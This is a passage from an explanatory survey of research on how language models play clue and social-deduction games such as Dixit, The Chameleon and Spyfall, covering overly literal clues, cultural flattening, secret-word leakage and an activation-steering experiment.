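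- Each guesser has only two cards to choose between, because there are three on the table and one is its own. Even with gibberish, two guessers voting at random would both be right one time in four, compared with one in 27 for all three in the four-player game.

Having fewer guessers explains only part of the difference. If three guessers vote independently and all find the card 59% of the time, each must find it 84% of the time. Two such guessers would both find it in 71% of rounds, well short of 91%. The rest presumably comes from the guessers being alike and having an easier choice. Gemini's advantage over GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also disappeared in the smaller game, perhaps because its clues could divide a mixed group of models but not two copies of one model.

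### What "obvious" depends on

The jump from 59% to 91% shows that the label depends on the guessers and the decoys as well as the clue. That is fair for scoring a game, since a storyteller is supposed to take account of the audience, but it means the percentage is not a fixed trait of the model.

How often a clue counts as obvious probably depends a great deal on the guessers' skill. Kommers and colleagues tried out a panel of four small models as guessers on 1,000 clues, 800 written by Gemma 3 27B and a Qwen model and 200 by people. When all four votes were valid, the panel was unanimous only 14% of the time. Even if every unanimous vote was for the right card and concerned a model's clue, fewer than one in five of the models' clues would count as obvious. In the Visual Allusions tournament, where the guessers were larger models, 52% of Gemma's clues counted as obvious. The guessers' ability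 can't account for the whole gap, because the two studies also used different cards and prompts, and the panel had one more guesser. Still, it would be a mistake to quote either number without saying who was guessing.

All the guessers in the Visual Allusions tournament were language models, and Ahuja and colleagues list the lack of a human comparison as a limitation. Models learn from much of the same text, so some people might well miss a pun that every model solves. On average, though, people and models may guess about equally well. When Mo and colleagues had five students match AI-written clues to pictures, the students were right 72% of the time, compared with 70% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

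For single clues, the agreement is much worse. Kommers and colleagues showed their panel 200 human clues from real four-player games, so they knew how the original guessers had voted. The people had split over 60.0% of the clues and the panel split over 60.5%, but often not over the same ones. Whether a clue divided the models predicted whether it had divided the people little better than a coin toss would. The share of guessers who found the card correlated at only 0.29 between the models and the people. Kommers and colleagues calculated that, allowing for the small number of votes, the correlation should have been about 0.53 if each clue were equally clear to both. Some clues must therefore be easy for models and hard for people, or the other way round.

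A rate based on hundreds of clues may therefore carry over to human guessers better than the label on any single clue. GPT-5's dragon pun, for example, was obvious to three models but might not have been to three people. The match between the overall rates is encouraging but not conclusive, because it comes from small models judging clues that people wrote, while in the tournament larger models judged each other's clues.

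### Newer models

No published results from Visual Allusions or a similar picture-clue game seem to cover the strongest models of late 2026. Ahuja and colleagues note that newer models came out after they finished their experiments, and the abstract they presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 still gives the same 60% for the best performer. Kommers and colleagues, writing in September 2026, tested only models small enough to run on a single graphics processor. They leave the question of whether Claude Fable 5 would make the same mistake to future work.

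They suspect that larger models could handle the current game, because Gemma already does well at it, and they suggest adding more decoys to make it harder. They may be right, but size and general ability were not enough in the 2025 models. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are much more capable than Gemma at most things, and both gave their card away more often.

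## How do people's clues differ from models' clues?

Every player in the Visual Allusions tournament was a language model, so the results don't show whether people would have done better with the same cards. In September 2026, Kommers and colleagues compared people with models by having six language models write new clues for the cards from 350 rounds of Dixit that people had played online. The people's clues were usually ambiguous and often alluded to a film, a song or a book. The models tended to describe the picture and hardly ever referred to anything outside it.

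### New clues for old cards

The human clues come from a games website where people played Dixit between 2012 and 2021. Kommers and colleagues used only five-player rounds, so each clue came with the storyteller's card, four decoys and the votes of four guessers.

The models were Gemma 3 27B from Google, two Qwen models from Alibaba, GLM-4.6V-Flash from Zhipu AI, Kimi-VL from Moonshot and ERNIE-4.5-VL from Baidu. They have between 9 and 35 billion parameters, and anyone can download them. Each model saw the storyteller's card but not the decoys, and was asked for a clue of three to six words. One prompt gave only the rules, including the aim that some but not all of the other players find the card. A longer prompt added advice on how to achieve that aim. The six models wrote 4,200 clues.

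One of the cards was the cloaked woman in the snow for which the human storyteller said "Let it go". The models wrote these clues for it:

| Model | Rules only | Rules and advice |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | "A woman in a long blue cloak" | "The lone wanderer in the vast, silent expanse" |
| Qwen3.5-35B | "Girl in green coat in snow" | "Cold winds of change are coming" |
| Qwen3.8-27B | "Long hair blowing in wind" | "Walking through frozen tears" |
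| ERNIE-4.5-VL | "A figure in a long cloak" | "A lonely wanderer in a long coat" |
| Kimi-VL | "A woman with a head injury" | "a beacon of hope amidst despair" |
| Gemma 3 27B | "Lost in wintry contemplation" | "Lost in quiet contemplation" |

Raters judged the first four clues in the "rules only" column to be overspecified, but only ERNIE's in the other column. None of the twelve clues depends on knowing a song, a story or a person. For another wintry card, the human storyteller said "Christina Rossetti", presumably because she wrote "In the Bleak Midwinter", and one guesser in four picked the right card. The models' clues for that card included "A ghost made of paper" and "Snowman built by a child".

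In *Artificial Intelligence and Social Card Games*, Hendrix and Spronck studied clues from the same website to build a program that could guess the card. They distinguish clues that relate directly to the picture from clues that take an extra step. For one surreal card, some players said "The Truman Show". Others said "Cue the sun", a line from that film, so a guesser had to get from the line to the film and then to the card. "Transylvania" would take a similar extra step for a card showing a man who looks like a vampire.

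### Four ratings for each clue

The raters saw each clue with all five cards from its round. They chose the card they thought it referred to, and then scored the clue from 1 to 3 on four scales:

- **Calibration:** from 1 (points to no card in particular) to 3 (overspecified), with 2 as the ideal.
- **Cultural knowledge:** 1 if ordinary English is enough to understand the clue, 2 if it takes widely shared knowledge, such as a major religious story, and 3 if it takes specialised knowledge, such as a line from a particular film.
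- **Literalness:** how far the clue describes what is in the picture.
- **Figurativeness:** how far it relies on metaphor, allusion and the like.

Five of the paper's authors rated 150 clues in this way, without knowing who or what wrote each clue or which card was correct. One rater looked up possible references so that the scores wouldn't depend on who recognised them. For example, "Colors of the wind..." sounds like a vague description of the weather to anyone who doesn't know the song from *Pocahontas*.

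The set contained 78 human clues, 35 from Gemma and 37 from Qwen3.5. The models had written all of theirs with the longer prompt. These were the average scores:

| | People | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3.5-35B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration | 1.93 | 2.01 | 2.75 |
| Cultural knowledge | 1.82 | 1.18 | 1.12 |
| Literalness | 1.55 | 1.86 | 2.55 |
| Figurativeness | 2.37 | 2.25 | 1.64 |

Gemma's clues were about as ambiguous as people's, while most of Qwen's fitted only one card. Neither model used much cultural knowledge.

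It is unclear how closely the five raters agreed. Kommers and colleagues report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, with 0.80 or more conventionally considered good. One passage gives values between 0.86 and 0.93 on the four scales, and another gives values between about 0.80 and 0.90. On calibration, though, a single rater's scores correlated at only 0.60 with the average of the other four. If individual raters agreed with an alpha of 0.80, that correlation should be nearly 0.9. Individual scores were therefore probably noisier than the alphas suggest, although averaging five of them removes much of the noise.

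Five people could not rate thousands of clues, so Kommers and colleagues had two Google models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, rate the rest. They first compared the models with the human raters on the same 150 clues. The models' calibration scores correlated with the human average at 0.68 and 0.62, about as well as one person's scores matched the others'. For cultural knowledge, the correlations were 0.77 and 0.79. The models picked the right card for 65% and 62% of the clues, compared with 57% for the human raters.

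This check is reassuring but incomplete, because none of the 150 clues came from the rules-only prompt. The results for that prompt depend entirely on the Gemini raters, which no human panel has checked there. The raters may well be accurate on those clues too, since plain descriptions are probably easier to judge than figurative ones.

### What the models did when given only the rules

Given only the rules, all six models wrote more specific clues than people did. Both Gemini raters judged 28% of Gemma's clues overspecified, 41% of Kimi's and 93% of GLM's, compared with 2% of the human clues for the same cards. The table gives the average scores and how often the raters picked the right card.

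| | Calibration | Literalness | Figurativeness | Right card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | 1.61 | 2.42 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.43 | 2.34 | 1.94 | 97% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.52 | 2.50 | 1.48 | 83% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.70 | 2.70 | 1.41 | 95% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.86 | 2.87 | 1.18 | 99% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.87 | 2.87 | 1.19 | 99% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.96 | 2.99 | 1.03 | 100% |

Each model's calibration and literalness scores are almost identical. The raters may have assumed that any literal description fits only one card, in which case the two scales measured much the same thing. The last column is better evidence, because a rater's pick is either right or wrong. It confirms that the models' clues were much easier than the human ones.

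The Gemini raters weren't unusually bad at human clues. Hendrix and Spronck calculated that players on the website found the storyteller's card 45.0% of the time when there were five cards on the table. But players know which of the five cards is their own and can rule it out. If the Gemini raters could also have ruled out one decoy, their success rate would have risen from 34% to about 41%, assuming their wrong choices were spread evenly.

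Other evidence also suggests that people find models' clues easier than human ones. With six cards on the table, players on the website guessed correctly from human clues 40.2% of the time, while students in Mo and colleagues' study matched 72% of AI-written clues to the right picture out of six. The comparison is rough because the cards and people differed, and real players choose their decoys to fit the clue.

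### Ambiguity collapse and cultural flattening

Kommers and colleagues call the models' tendency to leave no room for doubt "ambiguity collapse". *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) introduced the term for cases in which a model picks one meaning of a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the discussion that people would normally have about it. In 2023, for example, an Iowa school district had to remove library books that depicted "sex acts", and used ChatGPT to screen the catalogue instead of having people review each book.

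Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe possible harms at three levels. People may lose the chance to deliberate, they may act on a distorted version of a concept, and over time a society's vocabulary may narrow. In one example close to the problem of subtext, a tutoring chatbot was asked about the green light in *The Great Gatsby* and gave a single meaning for a symbol that readers have long interpreted in different ways.

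The Dixit study extends this idea from reading to writing, because its models wrote clues that were not ambiguous enough. The two habits may be related, but a model could have one without the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also point out that a model often has to choose one meaning to be useful, and that this is a concern only when it causes harm.

Models' clues rarely contain cultural references, a pattern Kommers and colleagues call "cultural flattening". The Gemini raters judged that 43% of human clues needed some cultural knowledge, including 11% that needed specialised knowledge. Only 3.9% of the models' clues needed any. The human figure may be too low, because the five human raters gave human clues an average cultural-knowledge score of 1.82, while the Gemini raters gave a larger set of human clues an average of 1.46.

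An allusion is useful in Dixit because it can divide guessers by what they know. Kunda and Rabkina describe an extreme case in which graduate students in Brazil played Dixit to learn software design and could use only technical terms as clues. For a card showing a rabbit in front of three doors, a player could say "Strategy", the name of a standard technique for switching between algorithms. Classmates who had done the reading would probably get it, while the rest would have to guess. The models' moody phrases, such as "Lost in quiet contemplation", take no special knowledge to understand, so guessers who miss the card just happened to prefer another one.

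But players can use a familiar phrase without alluding to its source. Hendrix and Spronck found that players used "always look on the bright side of life" for many different cards, not necessarily as a reference to the Monty Python film it comes from. The number of cultural references found therefore depends partly on whether raters count song titles and quotations that have become everyday sayings.

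Human clues were also more varied. Kommers and colleagues measured twelve surface features of each clue, such as its length, its grammar and how concrete its words were. On these features, 99.8% of the models' clues fell within the normal range of human clues, but only 23% of human clues fell within the models' range. Each model's clues had their own narrow style, and Gemma's was furthest from GLM's. The comparison is partly unfair because the human clues came from many people, each of whom might have a narrow style too, and because only the models had a word limit.

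### Asking models to think about the other players

The longer prompt told the models not to make the answer obvious. It asked for something that could apply to many cards and that exactly two of the four other players would get right. It recommended "emotions, metaphors, allusions" and other figurative or abstract language, and asked the model to think about how the others would perceive the clue. These were the results:

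| | Calibration | Literalness | Figurativeness | Right card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.01 | 1.61 | 2.42 | 34% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.07 | 1.85 | 2.55 | 87% |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | 2.21 | 1.96 | 2.61 | 83% |
| Kimi-VL | 2.21 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 72% |
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | 2.38 | 2.23 | 2.33 | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.42 | 2.30 | 2.10 | 92% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.43 | 2.37 | 1.97 | 95% |

Every model's calibration improved, and GLM's improved most. Gemma's nearly matched people's. The raters judged that 98% of its clues left the right amount of doubt, compared with 97% of human clues. The other five models were still more specific than the human storyteller on 31% to 57% of the cards.

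Although the prompt included a request for allusions, it had no detectable effect on cultural knowledge scores, and the models' averages stayed between 1.01 and 1.07. Neither prompt included information about the other players. Kommers and colleagues suggest that adding it, or a cue like British spelling, might draw out more references. The people on the website alluded to films and songs anyway, although they were probably often playing with strangers.

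The longer prompt contained several pieces of advice, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The models may have taken the other players into account, or they may only have followed the instruction to be figurative.

More figurative clues were not always better calibrated. GLM's clues were the most figurative in the study, even more than the human ones, yet 12% of them were overspecified. ERNIE and Kimi were about as figurative as people but more specific. The literalness scores may explain this. All six models were more literal than people, and the more literal a model's clues were on average, the more specific the raters found them. The models often seem to have added figurative language to a description instead of replacing the description. ERNIE's "A lonely wanderer in a long coat" sounds wistful, but it still mentions the coat, so a guesser only has to look for one. The five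 human raters noticed that some models similarly tried to be ambiguous by describing a visible feature vaguely, for instance with "wispy" or "fluffy" for a cloud.

Mo and colleagues also found that the most creative clues were not the most successful. Their human raters gave Gemma 3 12B the highest score for creativity, but only 20% of its clues were just right, compared with 32% for the larger Gemma 3 27B.

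### How close did Gemma really come?

A clue can leave a rater unsure and still make one card the best guess. When Gemma was given the longer prompt, raters said that nearly all its clues left real doubt, but they picked the right card 87% of the time. They scored human clues almost the same on calibration, but picked the right card only 34% of the time.

Points in the game depend only on how the guessers vote, so a calibration score close to the human one doesn't mean that Gemma would do as well as a person. If four guessers each had an 87% chance of finding Gemma's card and voted independently, all four would find it 57% of the time, and Gemma would score nothing in those rounds. The true figure could be lower, because people might find Gemma's clues harder than the Gemini raters did. Kimi's clues scored slightly worse on calibration but might well earn more points, because the raters found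 the card only 72% of the time.

The calibration score overstates how well people do, too. The raters approved of 97% of human clues, but human storytellers scored in only 60% of the 200 four-player rounds that Kommers and colleagues checked separately.

### People and a model at the same table

Balepur and colleagues had already noticed in October 2025 that models gave literal clues where people alluded to popular culture. The three authors played three games of Dixit against GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They averaged 30.3, 25.7 and 20.3 points per game, and the model averaged 22.0. The model outscored one author mainly because that author scored only 14 in the last game. It finished third twice and fourth once.

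The human clues in Balepur and colleagues' game logs included "Rapunzel" and "Marceline from Adventure Time" (a cartoon series). The models' clues averaged 11.0 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 3.6 for people's. They also matched the pictures more closely than people's did on CLIPScore, an automatic measure of how similar a text is to an image.

GPT-4o mini was occasionally subtle. It gave one card the clue "A chef of creativity, mixing flavors from the past", and only one of the three people found the card.

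These games add little to the larger study's evidence. Judging by the points, the model was storyteller only about ten times across the three games. The people it played against had designed the experiment, and it had been told to give a phrase that describes the image. Still, the same contrast appeared on different cards, with no word limit and with different models.

### Was the comparison fair?

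The word limit probably didn't cause the models' lack of ambiguity. Human clues averaged 4.0 words, well within the limit, and GLM's clues were equally long with both prompts although their calibration was very different. But the limit could have reduced the number of cultural references, because many of the best ones are names, and models were told to use at least three words. That ruled out "Rapunzel" and "Christina Rossetti" for any model that followed its instructions.

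Unlike the models, the people also chose their own cards, so a storyteller who thought of *Frozen* could play the card with the woman in the snow. This freedom may explain some of the gap in cultural references. It is less likely to explain why the models' clues were so specific, since the model storytellers in Ahuja and colleagues' experiments chose from a full hand, had no word limit, and still gave mostly obvious clues.

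Regular players on the website also had the advantage of knowing the 84 cards. Hendrix and Spronck tested their program on 5,510 clues, and it matched 16% of them to an identical earlier clue for one of the cards on the table. Some allusions had evidently become customary for certain cards. Kommers and colleagues left repeated clues out of their sample, but the players still had experience of how others had reacted to a card before.

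Another weakness is that the authors were raters. They expected people to use more cultural references, because they had noticed this informally and designed a scale to measure it. They didn't know who had written each clue, but they could probably guess that "Christina Rossetti" came from a person. The Gemini raters, who were not told the hypotheses, reached the same main conclusions on the same 150 clues, so the authors' expectations probably didn't produce the result.

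The models were also small and had their reasoning modes switched off, which matters more. The longer prompt told them to think about the other players but to respond with only a clue, so they couldn't write out any thoughts. Size made no clear difference among these six. The two Qwen models, which differ in size and design, had nearly identical scores, and Gemma did better than the larger of them. In Visual Allusions, much larger models with reasoning switched on also gave mostly obvious clues, so neither greater size nor reasoning seems to be enough to remove the problem.

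Cultural flattening may not apply to all models. GPT-5's clue "Root privileges, above the weather" relied on a computing term, a kind of specialised knowledge that the small models almost never used. The clue was obvious to the other models in the game, but people who have never administered a computer might have missed it. Nobody seems to have counted how often the larger models make such references.

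## Why do models lose when they must hint at a secret word?

In The Chameleon, a party game from Big Potato Games, everyone except one player, the chameleon, knows a secret word. Each player says one word as a clue, and the group then votes on who the chameleon is. Players who know the word have to hide it from the chameleon without knowing who that is, whereas a Dixit storyteller doesn't mind which guessers understand her.

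In *Do LLMs Strategically Reveal, Conceal, and Infer Information?*, Karabag, Sobotka and Topcu (2025) had language models play the game. The models were fairly good at spotting the chameleon, but their clues revealed the secret word to it, which is enough to lose.

### A round of The Chameleon

All the players, including the chameleon, see a card with a category and sixteen possible secret words. In one game, the category was historical periods and the secret was "industrial revolution". The other words included the Bronze Age, the Renaissance, the Roman Empire and the Cold War. Player 1 said "Factory" and player 2 said "Steam". GPT-4.1, as player 3, knew the secret and said "Textiles". Player 4 said "Coal". GPT-4.1 then voted for player 2.

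If the group votes for the wrong player, the chameleon wins. If the group votes for the chameleon, the chameleon gets one guess at the secret word and wins if it guesses correctly. The informed players therefore need to find the chameleon and also keep it from guessing the word.

If player 1 knew the secret, their side probably lost this round as soon as they spoke. "Factory" fits the industrial revolution better than anything else on the card. A chameleon who heard it could say "Steam" or "Coal" to blend in, and could still name the secret if the other players voted against it.

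Players of the board game discuss their suspicions before they vote. Karabag and colleagues left out this discussion and had everyone vote at the same time.

### Why it is bad to say too much or too little

The informed players could refuse to give any information at all. They might all say "history", which the chameleon can easily copy, and then vote for whoever went first. With *N* players and *K* words on the card, that person is the chameleon with probability 1/*N*, and the chameleon then guesses wrong with probability (*K* − 1)/*K*. For four players and sixteen words, the informed players win with probability

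1/4 × 15/16 = 15/64, or about 23%.

Karabag and colleagues use this as a baseline. One player can't reach it alone, since anyone who says "history" after "Factory" and "Steam" will look like the chameleon. The whole team has to be equally uninformative, and the players had no chance to agree on that. But the informed players in each game were copies of the same model, which the researchers argue is similar to having a shared strategy.

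For their theory, the researchers assume that the informed players agree on a strategy beforehand and that the chameleon knows the strategy but not the secret. They begin with strategies in which players ignore earlier clues, so a player's chance of saying each word depends only on the secret.

A strategy is *concealing* if these chances are almost the same for every secret. The chameleon then learns little about the secret, but it can blend in, for example by giving a clue to a random word from the card. The voters' chance of identifying the chameleon is only slightly better than one in *N*, so the team usually loses the vote.

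A strategy is *revealing* if the chances of giving each clue differ clearly between any two secrets. The chameleon can then check which secret best fits the clues, and each extra player gives it more evidence. The team's chance of winning shrinks exponentially as the number of players grows, however well they vote. The paper's formulas for both results are somewhat stronger than its proofs support, so I trust their direction more than their exact figures.

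A team can do better by ruling out a few words at each turn. Suppose there are four players and fifteen words. The first player names three words that are not the secret, which leaves twelve. The next player rules out another three, and so on until three are left. The chameleon must also rule out three words, but it doesn't know which word is the secret.

| Chameleon's turn | Words left before its turn | Chance that it rules out the secret |
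|---|---|---|
| First | 15 | 20% |
| Second | 12 | 25% |
| Third | 9 | 33% |
| Fourth | 6 | 50% |

If the chameleon rules out the secret, the others know who it is and stop giving information. If nobody does, they vote for player 1. They find the chameleon 52% of the time. It then has three words to choose from, so it guesses wrong two times in three, and the team wins 35% of games, compared with 23% if they said nothing.

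For the general case, Karabag and colleagues prove that a team can win with probability at least

(ln(*N* + 1) + 0.4)/*N* × (*l* − 1)/*l*,

where *l* is the number of words that each player rules out. The advantage over saying nothing therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of players.

Players of the real game can't recite lists, but an ordinary clue can have a similar effect. One card lists fast food chains, and the secret is Burger King. "Patty" makes the pizza and chicken chains unlikely but leaves McDonald's, Wendy's, Five Guys and a few others, while "Whopper" leaves only Burger King.

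### How often did the models win?

The researchers ran 100 four-player games for each pairing. The three informed players were always copies of one model, and the chameleon was either another copy or GPT-5. The first three columns of results below cover games where all four players were the same model.

| Informed players | Found the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the word | Team won | Team won against GPT-5 |
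|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 64% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 58% | 96% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-4o | 66% | 91% | 6% | 1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57% | 92% | 4% | 6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 44% | 86% | 6% | 5% |
| Qwen3 32B | 38% | 71% | 11% | 2% |

All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 played with its reasoning effort set to low.

When playing against a copy of themselves, all the teams found the chameleon more often than the 25% expected by chance, but none came near the 23% win rate of a team that said nothing. GPT-5 found the chameleon more often than the word-eliminating strategy would, but still lost every game. It would have matched the 23% baseline if the chameleon had guessed the secret word wrong 37% of the time. The researchers discarded about 16 of GPT-5's 100 games because its reasoning ran too long, but no wins in the remaining 84 or so is still far too few to be bad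 luck.

The models lost partly because the chameleons were good guessers. Qwen3's 11% looks better than the other results, but it fell to 2% when GPT-5 was the chameleon. GPT-5 was also harder to find. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, found a copy of itself in 57% of games but GPT-5 in only 35%. A revealing clue helps a capable chameleon work out both the secret and what kind of thing to say.

But the clues would have been too revealing even for a much weaker opponent. The researchers tried to guess the secret from GPT-4o's clues by counting how often each clue appeared alongside each word on the card in Google search results. This crude method was right about 40% of the time after a single clue, compared with 6% for a blind guess. A GPT-4.1 chameleon could guess the secret about 85% of the time from the first informed player's clue alone, and about 95% of the time from all three clues.

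Earlier clues had usually given away the secret word, so later ones added little. The later clues were also less revealing when the researchers showed them to the chameleon without the earlier ones. Karabag and colleagues suggest that later players may have noticed the problem and become more careful. Or perhaps someone had already used the most obvious word.

Adding players didn't help either. Llama teams won 14% of three-player games, against a baseline of 31%, and 6% of four-player games, against 23%. With six or eight players they won 3%, against baselines of 16% and 12%.

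The win rates make the models look worse than the official scoring would, because the board game gives the chameleon fewer points for guessing the word than for escaping detection. But the researchers told the models that a correct guess meant a loss, so the models had no reason to allow one. No humans played, so it isn't known how often people would beat the baseline under these rules.

### Can researchers make the clues vaguer?

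Karabag and colleagues tried three changes to the informed players, using Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B:

- **Temperature:** They raised a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random.
- **Instructions:** They described a scale from 1 ("very cryptic and concealing") to 10 (highly revealing), and told the players to aim for 1.
- **Steering:** They changed the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, while it was choosing its clue.

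To steer a model, the researchers recorded its activations when it was instructed to play at level 3 and at level 9. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction for "reveal less" and added it to the activations in later games. Four games with a single card were enough to find this direction. In a larger set of 700 games, the activations lined up roughly in order of the level requested. Without any instruction, Llama's activations were at about level 6.

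These are the results when the chameleon was an unmodified copy of the same model:

| Informed players | Found the chameleon | Chameleon then guessed the word | Team won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, unchanged | 44% | 86% | 6% |
| Llama, higher temperature | 33% | 88% | 4% |
| Llama, told to be cryptic | 22% | 68% | 7% |
| Llama, steered | 21% | 48% | 11% |
| Qwen3, unchanged | 38% | 71% | 11% |
| Qwen3, higher temperature | 36% | 71% | 10% |
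| Qwen3, told to be cryptic | 40% | 68% | 13% |
| Qwen3, steered | 41% | 56% | 18% |

Instructions barely changed how often either team won. Steering had a larger effect, especially on how often Llama guessed the secret word as the chameleon, which fell from 86% to 48%. The researchers conclude that the models have "latent skills for strategic gameplay" that steering can bring out.

Llama's results don't support this. Steering made its clues vaguer, but it also stopped the team from recognising its own members, and detection of the chameleon fell from 44% to 21%, no better than voting at random. The chameleon still guessed the word about half the time. If the team had said nothing, it would have caught the chameleon about as often, and the chameleon would have guessed the word only one time in sixteen. Steered Llama won 11% of the time, less than half as often as the baseline.

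Some of Llama's clues suggest what went wrong:

| Secret word | Before steering | After steering |
|---|---|---|
| Burger King | Whopper, Bun, Patty | Sandwich, Fries, Vessel |
| Machu Picchu | Inca, Andes, Peru | Mountain, Fog, Terrain |
| Math | Calculator, Numbers, Equation | Puzzle, Code, Symbol |
| Scarf | Neck, Wool, Knit | Fabric, Texture, Pattern |

The new clues for "scarf" fit every item of clothing on the card, so a chameleon could have given any of them without knowing the secret. A word like "winter" would have been more useful, because it fits a scarf, a coat and a sweater but not shorts. Steering can make a model vaguer, but it pushes every clue in the same direction, regardless of the card or what the other players have said. The model still has to choose a clue that gives its teammates some information.

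Instructions had a similar effect on Llama. They halved detection of the chameleon and also reduced its correct guesses of the secret word, so the model evidently became more cryptic when asked, but this didn't help it win.

Qwen3 provides better evidence of a latent skill. When steered, it found the chameleon about as often as before, while the chameleon's success at guessing the word fell from 71% to 56%. This is what you would expect if the clues had become more selective. But the team's win rate rose only from 11% to 18%, which is still below the baseline, and a rise of that size over 100 games could easily be chance. The clues were also still obvious to a stronger chameleon. When GPT-5 played that role, it guessed the word 88% of the time and steered Qwen3 won 3% of games.

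The steering experiment shows that the models keep track of something like how revealing a clue should be, and that changing this affects what they say. Karabag and colleagues think the models aim for a reasonable balance but underestimate how much others can infer. Later work on the same game tests this explanation by comparing what models believe with what they do.

### Did newer models give better clues?

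*SNEAK* (Avsian and Heck, 2026) reduces The Chameleon to a single clue, which makes it easier to score. A model sees a category, up to twelve words and the secret, and writes a message of one to five words. A simulated ally, who knows the secret, must pick this message out from five decoys. A simulated chameleon must guess the secret from the message. Three older open models play both the ally and the chameleon.

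*Utility* measures how well the ally does and *leakage* how well the chameleon does, both on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100 (perfect). Each clue's combined score is its utility multiplied by the fraction that did not leak. For the secret word "hat", "rabbit" scores well because it makes sense to someone who knows the secret and thinks of a magician, but it doesn't immediately suggest a hat to someone who doesn't. One model gave the clue "Fetch" for "dog", and the chameleon guessed the word almost every time.

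| Source of the clue | Utility | Leakage | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (best of three clues) | 91 | 34 | 59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 92 | 59 | 35 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 95 | 67 | 29 |
| A synonym for the category | 31 | 8 | 28 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 99 | 75 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88 | 69 | 22 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63 | 50 | 21 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 12 | 10 |

GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer than the models in Karabag and colleagues' study but older than the strongest models of December 2026. None of them did as well as giving a synonym for the category. Gemma 3 27B did best, and it had also given the fewest obvious clues in Visual Allusions. Gemini 3.1 Pro's clues scored little better than random words, so its problem was probably something other than a lack of subtlety.

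Avsian and Heck conclude that people are far better at this task, but the comparison wasn't fair. The human score uses the best of three people's clues for each secret, while each model had one attempt. The models were also told to "strongly hint at the secret word" and to look for a property that "uniquely characterizes" it, while people were told not to make the answer obvious and to avoid naming the most distinctive feature if this would give the secret away. A model that wrote "Fetch" was therefore following its instructions.

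The researchers also had models write a clue and then a second clue based on the first. This extra step away from the secret helped some models but not all. It reduced Gemma's leakage from 59 to 26 and raised its combined score from 35 to 41, although its utility fell from 92 to 63. Qwen3-235B's combined score rose from 26 to 34. GPT-5.4's leakage rose from 50 to 68, and its combined score hardly changed.

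### What happens when the players discuss their clues?

A player can give a careful clue and then reveal the secret word while explaining the clue. In *SocialGym*, He, Zhou and Sap (2026) ran tournaments between ten models in several games, including a version of The Chameleon with discussion. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o never gave the secret word as a clue, but during the discussion GPT-5-mini named it in 70% of its games as an informed player, and GPT-4o in 96%.

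In one game the secret was "rugby", and GPT-5-mini's players gave the clues "scrum", "tackle", "ruck" and "lineout". One of them then said that all four clues pointed to rugby. Players were asked to justify their suspicions in the discussion, and they did this by showing how well each clue fitted the word. The prompt included no warning that the chameleon could read the discussion, although it listed the chameleon as a participant and the chameleon's own messages appeared there.

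A caught chameleon guessed the word in 63% of games when an informed player had said it, and in only 15% when nobody had. The second figure is much lower than any in Karabag and colleagues' results, but this may be due to weak guessers rather than subtle clues. The chameleons in this tournament included models with as few as 1.7 billion parameters, and they often failed to guess the word even after someone had said it. GPT-5 would have had little trouble guessing the word from clues such as "scrum" and "lineout".

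Some of the small models gave much more obvious clues. Half of the ten models gave the secret word itself as their clue in at least some games, and Qwen3-1.7B did so in every game. When the secret was "sleet", all four of the Qwen3-1.7B players who knew the word said "sleet".

### Spyfall

In Spyfall, every player except the spy knows the group's location. The players question each other about it, and the spy tries to work out where they are. Karabag and colleagues cite an early experiment by Munyeong Kim and Sungsu Kim (2023), who noticed that the non-spy players relied too heavily on keywords that gave the spy hints.

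In *Multicultural Spyfall*, Wibowo, Elsetohy and colleagues (2026) ran 9,000 five-player games in four languages with six small or older models. Some games used ordinary places, and others used landmarks or dishes from China, Egypt and Indonesia. The players saw a list of thirty possible answers.

Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash never named the secret. Llama 3.1 8B named it in 17% of its English games and 37% of its Indonesian ones. The other three models almost never named it in English. Yet spies who guessed an ordinary place in English were right 67% of the time, compared with one time in thirty for a blind guess, so most of the correct guesses must have come from hints.

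Not every hint was necessarily a giveaway, because the spy heard at least six questions and answers before it could guess, and it could wait until it was confident. Spies' accuracy also depended on their knowledge. It fell to 24% for Egyptian dishes, but the models were often unfamiliar with the food, so the drop is weak evidence of subtler clues. In some games where the secret was an Indonesian herbal drink, weaker players that had been given the secret described it as if it were fried food.

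The study by He and colleagues found more outright leaks. Six of its ten models, including GPT-4o mini and Qwen3 32B, named the location in 19% to 82% of their games as informed players. A Qwen model close in size to Qwen3 32B did so in under 1% of Wibowo and colleagues' English games. The two studies used different versions of the game and different prompts, so these rates reflect the set-up as much as the models.

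Among the ten models He and colleagues tested, those that kept the secret better tended to score higher on FANToM, a test of theory of mind. The correlation was 0.85 in The Chameleon and 0.91 in Spyfall, compared with only 0.34 to 0.51 for two tests of general knowledge and reasoning. This fits the idea that keeping a secret depends on tracking what others know, though ten models are too few to confirm it.

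### When plain descriptions do little harm

In Undercover, most players are civilians with the same secret word, such as "football", and a few undercover players have a similar one, such as "basketball". At first, nobody knows which group they are in. In each round, the players describe their words and then vote someone out. The civilians win if they remove all the undercover players, and the undercover players win if they survive until the two groups are equal in size.

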